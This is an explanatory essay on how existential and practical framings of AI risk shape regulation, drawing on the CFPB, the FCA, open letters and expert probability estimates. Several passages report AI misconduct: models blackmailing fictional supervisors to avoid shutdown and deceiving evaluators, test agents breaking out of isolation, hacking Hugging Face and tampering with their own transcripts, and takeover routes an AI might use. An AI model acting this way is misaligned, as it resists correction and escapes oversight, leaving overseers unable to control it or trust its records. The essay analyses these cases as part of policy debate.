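# Existential or practical: how the framing of AI risk shapes AI regulation

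## What are the two ways of framing AI regulation, and how did they come to be opposed?

AI regulation is the laws, supervisory rules and official guidance that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. Arguments for it come in two main kinds. Some people want rules because advanced AI could take control of the future from humans, or kill everyone. Others want rules because AI systems already help to refuse loans, screen job applicants and trade shares, and someone must be held responsible when the systems do these things badly.

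Two short texts, published almost exactly a year apart, show the contrast. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, among the signatories, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models.

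On 26 May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lending in the US, had addressed the much smaller question of whether a lender must give a rejected applicant specific reasons even when its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them accurately. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) says that it must. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Complex lending algorithms cannot excuse failure to provide specific principal reasons* (2022), quoted the agency's refusal to excuse a lender whose technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". Another firm, Goodwin, pointed out in *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) that the people who developed the model may not know the reasons either.

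The CFPB withdrew this circular in May 2025, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), an entry in a consumer-law library. The withdrawal did not repeal the lending statute behind the circular, and other regulators ask for much the same thing. In October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) described firms that use AI responsibly as having controls "to ensure that decisions can be explained". According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA offered this as good practice under its existing rules and proposed no new ones.

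Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its causes, harms and remedies stand out over others. The texts of 2022 and 2023 differ on all three. The signatories warn that the growing power of AI could lead to human extinction, and they call for a global remedy. The CFPB is concerned with lenders that choose tools they cannot interpret, which leaves rejected applicants not knowing why they were turned down, and its remedy is a letter explaining the decision.

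An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People concerned about this risk most often discuss loss of control as the route to it, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A practical risk is a harm that AI systems in use already cause or could soon cause, and that an existing authority could investigate. This is usually a sector regulator, which has legal powers over a single field such as finance or medicine. Much of what sector regulators ask about AI concerns explainability, the degree to which a firm can give the reasons for a system's output to the person who needs them. These reasons need not be technical. Lewis Silkin, in *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), reported that the FCA wants consumers to know when a firm is using AI, what the AI's limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong.

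People still treat existential risk and present harms as competing concerns. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for fund managers by the law firm Travers Smith, opens with one Anthropic researcher's estimate of a 10% chance that AI will annihilate humanity, then remarks that cynics might think such numbers steer discussion away from discrimination and intellectual property. The claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms is called the distraction hypothesis. The briefing is commentary and offers no evidence for this claim, but it shows how readily a practising lawyer sets the two concerns against each other.

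### Four distinctions under one heading

The single contrast between "existential" and "practical" combines four distinctions: how severe the harm is, how soon it comes, how good the evidence for it is, and whether the rule applies to the AI model or to its use. The four align in the two texts above, but many other harms fit the existential framing on some distinctions and the practical framing on others.

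| Harm | Severity | Timing | Evidence | Where a rule could fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit refused without a usable reason | One household at a time | Now | Individual case files | The lender |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | From one firm to a whole payment system | Now | Incident reports and official warnings | The firm under attack, the model's developer, or both |
| Market manipulation by trading agents | Investors, possibly a whole market | Perhaps soon | Regulators' scenarios | Mainly the trading firm |
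| Extinction after loss of control | Everyone | In dispute | Expert judgement and inference from today's models | Mainly the model's developer |

A cyberattack could be both a practical risk and a catastrophic one, meaning a risk of very large harm short of extinction, which some laws define by deaths or money lost. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech he gave as the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026) warned that more capable models could help attackers find weaknesses as easily as they help defenders, and so let threats spread much faster. Travers Smith noted that UK regulators jointly warned in May 2026 that AI was already making fraud and cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more scalable. This harm is practical because it is already happening and financial supervisors already police how well banks withstand attacks. But an attack that stopped payments across a country would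 do far more damage than an attack on one broker, and the definition of a practical risk doesn't limit how large the harm can be.

The evidence for it is mixed. Rathi said that 98% of the operational incidents firms reported to the FCA in the previous year related to technology and cyber issues, but that figure doesn't count AI incidents separately. The example also doesn't settle who should carry the duty. A use-level rule imposes a duty that depends on what an AI system is used for, such as lending or hiring. Similarly, a supervisor can require a bank to know which AI suppliers it depends on. A model-level rule imposes a duty on the developer of an AI model, whatever the model is used for. A legislature could use one to make developers test a model's hacking ability before release. These rules usually apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A government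 worried about cyberattacks could sensibly want both kinds of rule.

Market abuse shows that a practical concern can also be speculative. The term covers insider dealing, unlawful disclosure of inside information, and market manipulation, all routine subjects for a financial regulator. Yet when the FCA surveyed new technology in June 2026, it looked well beyond existing cases. Mondaq's *AI In Financial Services* summarises the FCA's concern that groups of autonomous AI agents might manipulate markets through behaviour nobody intended, and that present surveillance systems might miss it. The FCA treated this as conceivable but reported no instance of it. In the same survey, it observed that public debate about AI "often moves faster than evidence of impact", which is a fair comment on both the existential debate and some of the FCA's own scenarios.

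Much of the disagreement is also about how much evidence a severe risk should require before regulators act. Someone who asks for documented harm before writing a rule will put the loan applicant first. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, argue instead that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They use commercial aviation as a benchmark. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the chance of an accident is around one in ten million per flight. They suggest this as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might threaten the human species.

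The rule is sound but incomplete, because its number sets how much risk is tolerable and doesn't measure the risk itself. Airlines can count flights and crashes, but nobody has a record of extinctions to count. A reader who accepts the rule still has to decide what would show that the risk from AI is above or below the limit.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Many writers reduce this opposition to a difference in time, with "near-term" people on one side and "long-term" people on the other. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, criticize both labels. "Near-term" is inaccurate because bias, inequality and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future. It can also belittle the people who work on these problems by implying that they are short-sighted. "Long-term" is probably inaccurate too, because much of the concern behind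 it rests on the control problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want, which may cause serious harm within a decade if it has not done so already. The label also flatters the people it describes by implying that they are farsighted.

Other words in the debate have similar faults. Using "safety" only for extinction risks implies that a biased policing tool doesn't threaten the safety of the people it singles out. Some people use "existential" to refer to the extinction of humanity, while others also apply it to threats to the existence of particular people or communities. Some arguments about whether AI poses "existential" risks are therefore about what the word means, and agreeing on a definition could resolve them.

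Bristow and colleagues describe two stereotypes, Ethics and Alignment, capitalising the names to mark them as caricatures, and then ask what separates the people behind them. The most important difference is factual. People near the Alignment pole think that, if development continues, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while people near the Ethics pole think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible or zero. This disagreement leads to disputes about urgency, money and proportionate regulation.

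The two groups also differ in their values. Alignment researchers tend to be utilitarian and consider the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations. Ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry most of the burdens. Someone could change their mind about the factual question and still hold the same values.

Both groups doubt that companies are willing to take responsibility, worry about competitive pressure, and support many of the same policy proposals. The paper also lists security professionals, open-source developers, investors, people in the majority world, and regulators, whom it treats as a separate group.

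The FCA, a sector regulator, and Ethics researchers both talk about present harms, so outsiders tend to group them together. But in the stereotype that Bristow and colleagues describe, Ethics is concerned with structural harms that existing legal frameworks do not capture. The FCA holds that its existing framework is the right place to start. These views about institutions are nearly opposite, and the label "near-term" hides the disagreement.

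The paper does not survey how many researchers fit either stereotype, and it omits some references because the subject was sensitive, so readers cannot check every attribution. It still supports well enough the modest conclusion that knowing someone worries about extinction, or about biased lending, is a poor guide to their other views.

### From one open letter to two camps, 2015–2023

In January 2015, a single open letter could still cover both AI's practical harms and its threat to humanity. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, hosted the letter, which called for research on how to gain AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reports that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were among the first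 to sign. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had both written about AI as a threat to humanity, signed alongside Microsoft's research director and the founders of DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) shows more than 11,000 signatures in all. The version that *AI Magazine* printed, Russell, Dietterich and colleagues' *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), describes research ranging from economics and law to computer security.

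Lawmakers then began by regulating AI according to its use. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would ban a few practices, impose heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and require little of most other uses. The CFPB's 2022 circular took the same approach. Both came before the public alarm of 2023, so the practical framing did not begin as a response to talk of extinction. General-purpose models fit poorly into the Commission's scheme because they have no fixed use. Bristow and colleagues' examples of collaboration across the supposed divide include open letters asking the EU to cover such models.

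Chatbots changed the audience for arguments about AI risk. On 22 March 2023, when millions of people were trying them, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) warns of "profound risks to society and humanity" and shows 31,810 signatures. Its demand was model-level, since the limit depended on how powerful a system was, regardless of its intended use. The closing paragraph compares AI with other technologies whose effects on society were "potentially catastrophic", a weaker word than "existential".

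Researchers who also wanted tighter control of AI companies soon objected that the letter gave disproportionate attention to speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing, as Bristow and colleagues recount. In *No need to wait for the future*, published on 15 May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science". They argued that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to people whom AI affects today. They also wrote about the environment, including the water that data centres use for cooling.

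The extinction statement appeared two weeks later. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, also named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and the release called it crucial to address damage that people already feel. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, in which the organisers explained that the most severe risks can be difficult to voice and that a succinct statement might help. But the sentence that people signed, short enough for newspapers to print whole, mentioned extinction and none of the harms that a consumer agency could investigate.

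Critics responded to the sentence. *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks rather than speculating about its potential* (2023), a notice that the Spanish research institute ELLIS Alicante posted on 21 June, called the existential risks "hypothetical". The full article, published in The Conversation, described superintelligent AI as a concept "even more speculative" than general AI, but said that decision systems already in use, from social media to the labour market, pose significant risks to society.

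Later in June, an editorial in the journal *Nature* took the same side. Price and Connelly quote its headline, "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and its closing contrast between "fearmongering narratives" and serious discussion of "actual risks". The editorial makes two separate contrasts, between future and present risks and between imaginary and real ones. A reader who confuses them will dismiss any future harm as imaginary, including the harm from trading agents that the FCA itself worries about.

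Price and Connelly had an interest in the debate, since Connelly directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Price had been its academic director. In their reply, dated 22 July 2023, they called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also said that only those who follow the newest systems can see some near-term threats, such as the use of language models to help develop weapons of mass destruction. They took no position on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, but they argued that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to rule it out and asked the journal to reconsider.

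## Why do some people treat AI regulation as an existential question?

Price and Connelly left open whether AI threatens humanity. People who think it does usually rely on an argument with five steps:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human abilities in almost every field.
2. The goals of these systems may not match ours.
3. If people lose control of such systems, they may never regain it.
4. Competition between companies and between countries discourages caution.
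5. Governments therefore need rules before the harm happens, because they may get no chance to make them afterwards.

Researchers can already collect evidence on the claims about abilities, goals and competition. Whether people could regain control is also a factual question, but nobody can test it directly without risking a permanent loss of control. The conclusion about rules is partly a value judgement, because it depends on how much people should give up now to avoid a harm that may never happen.

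*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out most of this reasoning and then tests three popular objections to it. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The paper also describes another route to extinction, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and this requires neither superhuman systems nor mismatched goals. But the literature focuses more on systems that escape human control, and that fear is behind the claim that regulation decides humanity's future.

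### Could AI systems surpass people?

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the newest models as already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. The argument for existential risk depends on much broader abilities. Many people who expect those abilities soon are thinking of an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. A machine that could improve its own intelligence would become better at improving itself, and could repeat the process until it far surpassed humans.

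*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026) examines whether this could happen. Its authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper starts from what AI companies report about their own work. Anthropic says AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says AI did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March.

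They describe a loop in which AI systems do more of the research that produces AI, which in effect enlarges the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better systems. Software matters most because a company can use an improved program almost immediately, while better chips take years to design and manufacture. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies now employ.

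Discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones, which works against the loop. Which effect is stronger depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* is exactly 1, and speeds up for as long as *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

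But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that several things could prevent such an explosion. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate. Productivity gains so far have not reached the level needed to start an explosion, though Chan and colleagues think they are probably getting close.

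Two other papers add reasons for doubt. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, found that the most extreme kind of growth, in which capability heads towards infinity at a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, though growth could still be faster than exponential. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. Gains in efficiency alone eventually stall, because the tasks that AI cannot do hold up the rest.

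Direct measurement has not settled the matter either. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it called proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI published richer data the same month and found only a small increase on a similar measure.

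Researchers disagree about what current methods can achieve. The news site Cybernews polled 103 of them online in early October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Yet 22.3% thought it already existed.

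The September paper makes a reasonable case that AI could improve very quickly, but a much weaker one that this would kill everyone. It mentions extinction only as the most extreme possible result of a loss of control. It also points out that superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time, and that AI could speed up safety research too.

### Would their goals match ours?

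The worry about goals begins with how hard it is to say exactly what we want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. An AI system might similarly pursue the goal its developers wrote down, even if they meant something else.

The second part of the reasoning is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate steps help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. These steps include staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping its goal unchanged. A system with a mistaken goal would therefore tend to resist people who tried to correct it, even without any malice towards them, because they would be in the way of that goal.

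Tests offer some support for this concern. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports of models that disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive evaluators, or tried to blackmail fictional supervisors who were about to shut them down. The deception and blackmail occurred in controlled simulations, so they show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

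Since July 2026, supporters can also point to a real break-in. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of roughly 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and each was supposed to work in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. In August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation, and OpenAI published its own account.

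The September paper also cites Anthropic's July report on three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, and an August report by the UK's AI Security Institute on agents that took unsanctioned actions during cyber testing.

The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that a leading company can fail to contain its own agents. Mother Jones presents it as a prominent example of models putting a good score ahead of their designers' wishes, which also fits the story of Midas. But OpenAI had given these agents hacking tasks, so the attack extended work they were already doing. Nothing in the summary suggests that they set out to harm people or survived beyond OpenAI's reach. Chan and colleagues write that more capable systems might form lasting networks of escaped agents. A break-in at a company is also a practical risk, which the police and existing regulators can investigate without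 taking a view on extinction.

### Could people regain control?

Many sceptics accept that a dangerous system is possible but expect plenty of chances to stop it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof computer was "don't build one". The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligent system would depend on people for energy and chips, so it would have reason to keep them alive until machines ran the whole economy. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. But by 2023 he regarded AI as an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

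Swoboda and colleagues divide these opportunities into those before a superintelligent system exists and those after. They think the later ones are nearly useless, because such a system could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into infrastructure and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. The earlier opportunities are more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. The danger could be hard to recognise because new abilities can appear in models without warning, and developers understand little of how their models work inside.

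This reply's argument about the later opportunities is weaker than it looks. It uses Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Those domains include persuasion, planning and hacking, so the system wins almost by definition. But the definition doesn't show that such a system will exist or that it would arrive all at once. If AI became superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it became superhuman at everything, which Chan and colleagues consider possible, people could have years when systems were dangerous but could still be stopped. How well people used those years would then matter more than whether the off switch worked.

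Another objection is that AI is dangerous only when combined with human failings: careless design, misplaced trust, malicious use and partisan regulation. On this view, we already have good reasons to reduce these failings, so we don't need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. Many researchers seem to agree with the first claim. According to Playtech, most respondents to the Cybernews poll thought the major risks came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society as it spreads.

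Swoboda and colleagues reply that several teams could each act sensibly and still create a danger if someone combined their results. If a defender counted this failure to coordinate as another human frailty, every harm from any technology would count too, and the advice to reduce frailty would be too vague to follow. Finding out which failings matter most might itself require research into extreme scenarios.

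I think of this objection's proper use as narrower than its defenders intend.

Better-run laboratories and more careful testing would reduce the danger under almost any view of AI risk, but that is no reason to stop studying the worst cases.

### Competition, and rules that come first

The 2023 pause letter was a small test of whether companies would slow down together. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no laboratory joined the pause, and the companies went on to release more powerful models. Governments compete too. According to Scripps News, President Trump argued that further restrictions could jeopardise American competitiveness, particularly against China. In Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a summary of interviews by WIRED, Bengio describes both the race between the two countries and the race between companies as a struggle for domination.

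Some evidence points the other way. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI laboratories to slow development voluntarily for safety reasons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that no amount of competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Whatever their motives, these are statements of intent by people whose companies are competing to develop AI. Lasting voluntary restraint would weaken the premise.

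If competition does discourage caution and a loss of control is permanent, regulators can't wait for harm before they act, as they usually do. A consumer agency can wait for rejected borrowers to complain, investigate the lender and then tighten the rules, but nobody could do this after an extinction. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Scripps News that developers should therefore have to show that they can control a system before they build it, to someone with the power to refuse.

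James Broughel takes nearly the opposite view in *Rules for Robots*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank. He would generally let risks emerge and deal with them as needed. He admits that this may not work for existential risks, but presumes that there would be early signs of trouble. Supporters of early rules could answer that the Hugging Face incident was one, though such signs help only if people agree on what they indicate.

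### What is a small probability worth?

The case for acting early often rests on expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction gives 80 million expected deaths, and even a 0.01% chance gives 800,000.

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 0.01% | 800,000 |
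| 1 in 10 million, the aviation benchmark | 800 |

The calculation cannot show which row is right, and the rows differ by a factor of up to a million. Expected deaths are also an average over possible futures, and in this example either nobody dies or everybody does. The calculation excludes future generations, and counting them would make the loss much larger.

The figure of 80 million expected deaths is a reason to look for a good rule, but it doesn't show whether a particular rule would help. That depends on how much the rule reduces the risk. A law that cut it from 1% to 0.9% would prevent 8 million expected deaths. Rules can also do harm. Broughel gives the example of golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which by some estimates was delayed by up to ten years because of European-style precaution. He also warns that a pause could let less careful developers take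 the lead. An essay in New Humanist warns that frightened democracies might adopt emergency powers and keep them.

In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price (2024) defends the basic reasoning without relying on an exact number. He returns to the rule he set out with Connelly, that graver dangers deserve attention at lower probabilities. Institutions already treat errors unequally for this reason. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks that when extinction is at stake, the heavier burden of proof should fall on those who want to set the concern aside.

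Price's main historical example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers there put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price concedes that the comparison with AI is imperfect, because the engineers had designed the system they were worried about, whereas today's AI experts are warning about systems nobody has built yet.

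Broughel objects that this kind of reasoning can become Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger with no weapon asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward. Pascal is almost certain that the stranger is lying, but if the promised reward is large enough, multiplying it by its tiny probability still gives more than the wallet is worth, so by this reasoning he should hand the wallet over. In the same way, a tiny chance of extinction could justify any cost and end all argument about policy. Broughel wants regulators to put the calculation aside and ask for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed remedy would work.

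Price replies that the objection doesn't fit AI, because the probabilities that experts claim are far from tiny. This answers the objection as stated, since people reasonably insure their houses against risks much smaller than 5% or 10%. But a mugger can claim a 10% chance as easily as one in a billion, so the reply depends on how sound the experts' estimates are.

The two men disagree less than their slogans suggest. Broughel accepts that strict oversight can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. Someone who believed the 10% figure could support early rules by that standard. The two still disagree about who has to prove their case while the figure is in doubt.

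### How much do expert estimates differ?

People in the field call their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe *p(doom)*. In *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, L'Express reported estimates of 0.1%, 10% and even 100%, and asked how anyone could calculate them.

Several of the latest estimates come from people inside AI companies. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who called his own figure "ridiculously high". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports the view of a safety researcher at Anthropic. According to Inc. Russia, in September 2026, the month he joined OpenAI's board, Paul Christiano gave figures for a catastrophic loss of control. The remaining estimates in the table come from New Humanist.

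| Who | What they estimate | Period or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in a 2023 survey (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Next 100 years, if superintelligence arrives | 5% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction | 30 years, without strong regulation | 10% |
| Neel Nanda | Extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Anthropic safety researcher | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
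| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None given | 10–25% |
| Paul Christiano | Catastrophic loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist | AI wipes out humanity | None given | Well below 1% |

These numbers measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Christiano's 15% covers disasters that some or most people might survive. Hinton's 10% applies if regulation is weak, so it is partly an argument for stronger rules. Even reports of surveys vary. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told TVW that the median view among researchers surveyed by the group AI Impacts was "something like a 10% chance" that AI kills everyone if development continues.

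No one can check the estimates against a record of past cases, either. Christiano calls his own estimate subjective. According to Mediafax, Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. The estimates also depend heavily on the premises of the argument. Someone who already believes that AI will soon surpass people and escape their control will give a high number, so the number adds little independent support for those beliefs. LeCun's low figure has the same weakness because it reflects his doubts about the premises.

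Surveys show that the concern extends well beyond a few famous people. In the Cybernews poll, 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Only 7.8% ruled it out. But 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good, while 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. With 103 respondents, the poll is large enough to show that such views are common among researchers but too small to measure precisely how common they are.

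The warnings grew more urgent towards the end of 2026. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By November, Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones called such a short timescale an outlier. Most people who feared an AI takeover still expected the greatest danger to be a few years away.

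## Why do sector regulators talk about practical risks instead?

On 19 October 2026, the same autumn as Christiano's six-month warning, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice it had found in financial firms' use of AI. They covered the treatment of consumers, governance, and resilience to failures and cyberattacks. In one example, a firm used AI to improve its replies to complaints. According to National Law Review, the firm first tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer.

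The FCA's role as a financial regulator would keep its attention on practical risks even if everyone who worked there agreed with Christiano. It pursues objectives set by statute, gives orders to firms that hold its licence, has to defend its decisions against legal challenge, and answers to Parliament when customers lose money. Its focus on practical risks therefore doesn't mean that it has considered the risk of extinction and thinks it small.

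### What the law tells regulators to protect

The FCA and the Bank of England share most of the supervision of British finance. The FCA is responsible for consumer protection, market integrity and competition, and the Bank for monetary and financial stability, according to a January 2026 report by Parliament's Treasury Committee quoted in The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*.

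Consumer protection covers a lending model that rejects disabled applicants, and market integrity covers trading agents that rig a share price. Neither would cover a system that escaped from its developer and never interacted with a bank. Human extinction would harm consumers, but by that reasoning every authority in the country would be responsible for preventing it.

Different bodies are responsible for different AI risks. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard listed five that had recently published material on AI in financial services, each with a different mandate, different legal tools and a different audience. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services* (2025) notes that the AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, is responsible for work on the safety of the most advanced systems. FCA officials who never mention extinction may be leaving it to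 the institute, or they may think the idea is nonsense. Their silence is poor evidence either way.

The remit also gives regulators a reason to sound hopeful and little to gain from raising existential risk, because the government wants them to support economic growth. In his June speech, Rathi told a technology industry audience that AI would reshape finance in any case, and that the question was whether firms would scale it up in Britain.

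### Whom regulators can give orders to

The FCA's powers mostly cover the firms it authorises and the activities it licenses, a boundary lawyers call the regulatory perimeter. A bank that builds its customer service on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic is inside the perimeter, so the FCA can make the bank test, monitor or turn off the system. The model's developer is normally outside it, so the FCA couldn't order the developer to postpone a training run or impose the other model-level rules favoured by people who fear a loss of control.

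The FCA's regulatory perimeter also causes problems far less severe than extinction. In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance by its executive director Sheldon Mills. One in five adults in an FCA survey were open to letting general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT make financial decisions for them, according to ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation*. Many may not know that they would have no formal recourse if something went wrong. Mills told the Financial Times that the FCA would need greater authority to keep up, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the FCA will review its perimeter within three to six months.

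Rathi was more cautious when he gave evidence to the Treasury Committee on 13 October. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), an article on a legal directory's website, reports that the FCA is not currently asking for new powers over AI. It wants first to make full use of its existing powers under financial services, competition and anti-money-laundering law, and to work with other regulators where their remits overlap. Rathi accepted that the boundary of what the FCA regulates may eventually have to change, because tools that give general information instead of a personal recommendation are currently not regulated at all. But he said this was a question for society and Parliament.

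Mills and Rathi seem to differ mainly about timing. Even the wider authority Mills discussed would treat ChatGPT as a source of money advice and would not regulate the training of its next version.

One existing power, the critical third parties regime, does reach technology companies. It allows regulators to oversee outside companies that provide critical services to the financial sector, and Rathi said in June that it was becoming "more important than ever". But the government has to designate a company before the regime applies to it. City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* reports that, more than a year after the powers came into existence, ministers admitted that they had not designated any technology giants. Designation would also only protect finance from the failure of a supplier, and a company that serves banks reliably could still build something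 dangerous to everyone else.

### Evidence that survives a challenge

Firms can challenge FCA penalties at a tribunal, and the FCA must consult the public and publish a cost-benefit analysis before making most rules. Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026), a summary of a July hearing, reports that the FCA conceded that lenders and claims firms had used litigation as a delaying tactic. A restriction based on one expert's subjective 15% chance of catastrophe would be much easier to attack than one based on a file of rejected loan applications.

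This helps explain why regulators spend so much time asking firms what they do. Before the FCA published the October examples, it invited firms to describe what was working and where they needed clarity, so that it could build an "evidence-led view" of AI in finance. The broadest evidence of this kind comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth joint survey with the FCA.

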